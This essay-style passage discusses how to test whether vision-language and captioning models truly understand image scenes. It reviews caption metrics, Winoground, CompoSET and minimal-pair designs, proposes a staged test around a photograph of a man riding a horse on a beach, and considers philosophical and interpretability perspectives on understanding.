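Real networks also get high scores for bad captions. Dai, Grandic and Macbeth (2019), in *Linguistic Variation and Anomalies in Comparisons of Human and Machine-Generated Image Captions*, ran a 2017 captioning network called NOC on the MSCOCO photographs. For a bathroom with one mirror, it output "A bathroom with a sink, mirror and a mirror". This caption scored in about the top 5% of the network's output on BLEU-2 and three similar metrics, including CIDEr. It scored 0 on a fifth metric, SPICE, which parses captions into a graph of their meaning. But SPICE ranked another caption above 99.99% of the rest, even though that caption described a kitchen as a bathroom and ended in rows of full stops.

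Some newer scores don't need human captions. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes a network that rates how well a caption fits the image. Such a network can mark down "a horse riding a man" only if it can tell who is riding whom, the same ability we wanted to test in the captioner. Even a perfect scoring network would measure only how good the caption is, so it would rightly give full marks to a captioner that copied our caption from a similar training photograph.

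### Captions that people couldn't use

Another approach is to test whether people can use a caption to identify the image it describes. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) showed people ten nearly identical frames from a video and asked which one a caption described. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Participants chose correctly 54.3% of the time with human-written captions, but only 12.8% of the time with captions from ClipCap, a 2021 network.

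The comparison was unfair to ClipCap. The people who wrote captions had seen all ten frames and knew they had to pick out what was distinctive, such as a barely visible backpack, while ClipCap received only the target frame. If our photograph were one of ten frames from a video of the ride, "a man riding a horse along a beach" would fit all ten, and readers would have to guess which frame it described, whether a person or a model had written it. Better evidence against ClipCap is that many of its captions were only vaguely related to the picture.

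Oddly, a program that also tried to find the right frame did better with ClipCap's captions than with the human ones. The program used CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. On the full set of 1,872 examples, it was right 27.9% of the time with ClipCap's captions and 17.4% with the human ones. With only three neighbouring frames to choose from, it still scored 48.7% with ClipCap's captions, when guessing would get 33.3%. ClipCap also uses CLIP to process images, so some small feature of a frame may have tipped ClipCap towards one word and then led the program back to the frame. If so, the captions carried information that English readers couldn't extract. This was one pair of old systems, but it's a good reason not to use one network to judge whether another's captions are informative.

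*The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026) tests descriptions by having an image generator redraw the picture from them over several turns. Three people rated how closely the drawings resembled the original in 140 games played by GPT-5.2 and GPT-Image-1.5. In a wider comparison of similarity scores, pairs with a Gemini 3.1 model improved over the turns, while pairs with GPT-Image-1.5 hardly improved or got worse. A bad drawing could therefore result from either the description or the generator.

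### Unpredictable questions

Several researchers have proposed testing systems with questions about images instead of scoring their captions. Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, called their version a Turing test. Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Turing test for computer vision systems*, built a program that asks yes/no questions about a photograph. It chooses each question so that "yes" and "no" are about equally likely, given the earlier questions and their correct answers. A human operator supplies the correct answer or rejects the question as ambiguous. After the system answers, the program gives it the correct answer and asks the next question.

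If each question had two equally likely answers, a system that ignored the picture would have about a one in a million chance (1/2²⁰) of getting 20 in a row right. If each question instead had an expected answer that was right 90% of the time, like "horse" for "What is the man riding?", the same system would have about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) by always giving the expected answer.

The questions also follow a story. In an example from Brown University (2015), the program asks whether there is a person in a certain part of the picture, then whether there is a second person there, and then whether the two are talking. For our photograph, it might ask about a person, then an animal, then whether the person is on the animal. But it could ask the last question only if about half of the pictures with a person and an animal in that position showed riding. If nearly all of them did, the program would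 have to skip the question we care about most. The test therefore needs plenty of photographs in which the person is not riding, such as people leading horses.

The first version of the test used only street scenes, and its questions had a fixed form, so the system needed no skill with language. Unpredictable questions rule out guessing from the wording, but an object detector could still answer many of the early questions. A total score of 75% might mean that a system answered every question about objects correctly and guessed on those about relations, so the two kinds of question need separate scores.

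### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, used pairs of captions made of exactly the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". Each of their 400 examples has two such captions and two photographs, one for each caption. A system that registers only which things and words are present has no way to match them. The system rates how well each caption fits each photograph, which gives four numbers:

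| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Caption 1 | *a* | *b* |
| Caption 2 | *c* | *d* |

The correct pairings are *a* and *d*. Thrush and colleagues calculate three scores from them:

- The text score requires the right caption for each photograph, so *a* > *c* and *d* > *b*.
- The image score requires the right photograph for each caption, so *a* > *b* and *d* > *c*.
- The group score requires all four of these.

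If the four numbers are random, the chance rate for the text score is ½ × ½ = 25%, because the score depends on two comparisons that have no number in common, and each comes out right half the time. The same is true of the image score. The group score requires *a* and *d* to be the two highest numbers. This happens in 2! × 2! = 4 of the 4! = 24 equally likely orders, so the chance rate is 4/24, or about 16.7%. That is higher than 25% × 25% because the text and image scores use the same four numbers, so a high *a* helps with both.

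People scored 89.5% for text, 88.5% for images and 85.5% for the group. The best of the 2022 models, VinVL, had a group score of 14.5%, and CLIP had 8%. Both group scores are below chance. A model that knows something about the images can still do worse than random guessing, because if it always prefers the same caption, whichever photograph it receives, it can be right about only one of the two and fails every example. Most of the models scored 0% when both photographs came from the same series, with the same people and background.

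Newer models do far better. In October 2025 Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, reported a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1. They also argued that the group score is too strict, and proposed counting an example as correct if the right pairings have the higher total:

*a* + *d* > *b* + *c*

By this rule GPT-4.1 scored 91.38%, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first result above the human 85.5%. But there are only two ways to pair the captions with the photographs, so guessing now succeeds half the time. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance from chance to a perfect score each result covers:

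- GPT-4.1, group score: (69.75 − 16.67) / (100 − 16.67) ≈ 64%
- People, group score: (85.5 − 16.67) / (100 − 16.67) ≈ 83%
- GPT-4.1, new rule: (91.38 − 50) / (100 − 50) ≈ 83%

After the correction, GPT-4.1 only matches the human score. People would presumably also have gained from the new rule, because they judged one caption and one photograph at a time and never saw the pairs together.

The new rule does show that some low-scoring models had more useful information than their scores reflected. SigLIP-B16, a small contrastive model, went from 10.25% to 67%, well above the new chance rate. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, because GPT-5 didn't yet provide the probabilities they needed. The models in use in December 2026 would probably score higher, but some of any improvement could come from training on Winoground, which has been public since 2022.

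### Changing one thing at a time

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) criticised Winoground because its paired photographs usually show quite different places. In Winoground and similar collections, about 97% of the pixels differ between the two images of a pair, so a model might match images to captions without using the arrangement of the objects. In October 2026 they released 1,776 pairs of generated images that differ by one edit, which changes about 8% of the pixels on average.

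The first tests covered 22 models that, like CLIP, turn the image and the caption into separate vectors and compare them. None had a group score above chance, and the best reached 13.9%. The models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of the pairs when an edit changed the colour of one object, but 21 of the 22 passed 5.8% or fewer when an edit swapped the colours of two objects. They could often detect that something red had turned blue, but could seldom tell which of two things was red. This difficulty arises when a network adds up "brown", "horse", "white" and "dog" without keeping track of which colour belongs to which animal.

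Delisle and Perona also gave 200 of the pairs to three larger models, which had to choose between two captions or two images. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5 13.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12.0%. The chance rate here is 6.25% (1/2⁴) rather than 16.7%, because the models made four separate choices instead of producing four comparable numbers. Haiku and Flash therefore probably did somewhat better than guessing. They also favoured one position. Flash chose the right image 76.5% of the time when it came first and 30.0% when it came second, which is why the researchers asked every question in both orders.

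Only 45 of the 1,776 pairs swap the roles of two people or animals, the change that matters most for riding.

### A test for the beach photograph

These designs suggest a test that could separate four systems, all of which caption our photograph correctly:

- The memoriser finds the most similar photograph in its training data and copies the caption or answer stored with it.
- The guesser answers from the wording of the question and ignores the picture.
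- The labeller detects a man, a horse, sand and sea, and a language model answers from that list.
- The modeller represents how these things are arranged and uses this to answer.

Most steps of the test use a minimal pair, two pictures that differ in one respect that changes the right answer. A system passes only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so giving the same answer twice fails. Guessing by coin toss passes a quarter of the time.

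**Removed image.** We first ask all the questions without any picture, mainly to find out which ones the system can still answer, so that we can rewrite them. The work on mirages showed that whether a system reports that the picture is missing depends a good deal on its training.

**Edited image.** We replace the horse with a camel, leave everything else alone, and ask for a caption.

One test swaps the roles in a scene. "A horse carrying a man" and "a man carrying a horse" use the same words, and both scenes occur, since people sometimes carry foals. But a network that only labels objects might pass by telling a foal from an adult horse, without detecting who is carrying whom. We should therefore add a pair without that clue, in which a man in a red shirt carries a man in a blue shirt piggyback in one image and they swap places in the other.

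A follow-up inference test uses questions about what an image leaves out. For example, one photograph shows a man riding a horse and another shows him leading it, but neither shows the sand behind them. We ask the network whether that sand should have the man's fresh footprints in it as well as the horse's. The answer is no if he has been riding and yes if he has been leading.

Chen and colleagues report the philosopher James Woodward's view that understanding how a system works means being able to say what would happen if things were different. Suppose a photograph shows a horse walking away from the camera with the sea on its left. We ask the network whether three steps to the horse's left would take it into the water. Then we mirror the photograph and ask again, and the right answer changes from yes to no.

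In the **new viewpoint** test, we show the network four pictures and ask which one a photographer in a boat would have taken at that moment. All four show a man, a horse, sand and dunes, but only one has them in the right arrangement.

We set a human baseline by having people answer the same questions about the same pictures, and we drop any question they can't agree on. People also need to check the answer key. When Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions and answers from images alone, human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers.

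Here is what each system should do:

| Step | Memoriser | Guesser | Labeller | Modeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed image | Gives a stock caption | Answers "horse" | Has an empty list, so guesses or declines | Declines, if it has learned to |
| Horse becomes camel | "Horse", unless it has stored a similar camel | "Horse" | "Camel" | "Camel" |
| Swapped roles | Copies the familiar arrangement | Same answer twice | Same answer twice | Right both times |
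| Footprints | Same answer twice | Same answer twice | Same answer twice | No, then yes |
| Steps to the left | Same answer twice | Same answer twice | Same answer twice | Yes, then no |
| View from the boat | Right 25% of the time | Right 25% of the time | Right 25% of the time | Picks the right picture |
| Compared with people | Close on familiar scenes | Close where people could guess too | Close until arrangement matters | Close throughout |

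The camel task separates the labeller from the guesser, but only the last four tasks separate the labeller from the modeller. A benchmark made entirely of altered objects therefore can't show that a system grasps how a scene fits together. Each step also needs more than one photograph. With 20 scenes per step, a coin-tosser would pass 16 or more of the 20 pairs less than once in a million attempts.

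The pictures are hard to make. Wang and colleagues had to reject many of their generated images, partly because the generators seemed biased towards familiar arrangements. A generator prompted for a man carrying a horse, for example, may well draw the horse carrying the man. Delisle and Perona discarded 22.4% of their attempted edits.

### How real models do on these steps

Paired scoring makes a large difference to the edited-image step. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a small model, Qwen-3B, on 197 pairs in which an edit changed the number of something, such as an animal's legs. The model answered correctly for 138 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the edited ones, an average accuracy of 37%. Passing a pair requires both answers to be correct, so it can have passed at most 6 pairs, or 3%. For 131 of the 138 ordinary pictures it got right, it repeated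 its answer after the edit.

In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), showing a model the unaltered and altered pictures together often improved its answers about things that are easy to compare, such as counts and layouts. In several other areas, models still often gave the answer that fit the unaltered picture.

A model may also respond to an edit without changing its final word. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed objects from photographs, such as the ducks from a picture of children running near ducks, and measured how far the probabilities of the model's answers moved:

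TVD = ½ × Σ over answers *x* of |*p*(*x* | original) − *p*(*x* | edited)|

This distance is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities don't overlap. Suppose that replacing our horse with a camel lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.95 to 0.55 and raises "camel" from 0.05 to 0.45. The model still answers "horse", but the distance is 0.40, so the edit had a considerable effect. But the distance doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction, so it can only supplement the paired score.

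*Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) compared models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4.5 with people, using 100 examples per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90% to 97% on the relative positions of objects in a single picture, but no model scored above 70% on questions that combined several views, while people scored over 90%. The leading models in 2025 were therefore much closer to people at describing a layout than at working out how it would look from another viewpoint. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon could reliably tell left from right from the point of view of a person in a picture, so the gap may have narrowed.

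### What a finite test can't exclude

*Understanding Is a Process* recommends a series of tests for different dimensions of understanding. Passing all the steps above would rule out the memoriser, the guesser and the labeller, but the system might still use a separate shortcut for each step, such as checking whether a man's legs reach the bottom of the horse's outline.

Any finite list of pictures and questions also fits in some look-up table, as Block's machine illustrates. Keeping the pictures secret and making new ones for every test makes a table much less plausible, but the conclusion is still limited. Suppose a system makes no mistakes on 300 pairs drawn at random from a large supply. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would do this well with a probability of

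0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

We could then be fairly confident that the network fails on fewer than 1% of such pairs, but we would have learned nothing about how it handles scenes unlike those in the supply, such as a rider reflected in a shop window.

Failures are also hard to interpret. A model could miss the footprints question because the man's legs are too small in the picture, or because it misread the question. Giving the model the same facts in words would help tell these causes apart.

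### Whose verdict would change

On an ability-based account, a model that passed every step on enough new scenes, about as well as people do, would understand scenes of that kind. A model that passed only the camel step could recognise things but would not understand how they were arranged.

Sellars and Brandom would give little weight to the word "camel", since a parrot could learn to squawk it. They would give much more weight to the footprints and the steps to the left, because these test what follows from the description. Haugeland and Smith would want to know whether the model cares about getting the scene right, and none of these tests checks that.

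The results would matter less to causal theorists. Removing or editing the image helps test whether a caption depends on the horse in this photograph. But the network's answers can't show how its states came to have their functions, which matters on the selection theory. We need its training history to settle that.

No result would change Searle's verdict, because he thinks a program could pass every step without understanding anything. The same is true of anyone who thinks that understanding requires experience and that a system without experience could behave just as we do.

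On a model-based account, passing a behavioural test is good evidence of understanding but not enough to establish it, because a collection of shortcuts might produce the same answers as a representation of the scene. Researchers also have to look inside the network, and minimal pairs can help with that too. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrored photographs for which the correct answer was "left" or "right", and kept the pairs for which a model answered both versions correctly. It used these pairs for causal patching, which means copying some of the network's activations from one run into another and checking whether the answer changes.

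In the example of the horse and the sea, we could copy a few activations from the mirrored run. If this made the model answer that the horse would stay dry, those activations would evidently encode the position of the sea. If the same change also altered the model's choice of the view from the boat, the two answers would depend on a shared representation, since unrelated shortcuts would be unlikely to change together.

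Internal evidence can also explain a failure. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance* trained probes to read the number of legs from each layer of a network, and compared two changes caused by an edit:

*u* = (probe's preference for the new number after the edit) − (the same preference before it)

*M* = (model's preference for the new number after the edit) − (the same preference before it)

If *u* is large and *M* is close to zero, information about the extra leg reached that layer but hardly affected the answer. If both are close to zero, the probe found no sign of that information in the layer. The first model might answer correctly with a better prompt or a little more training, while the second would probably need better vision.
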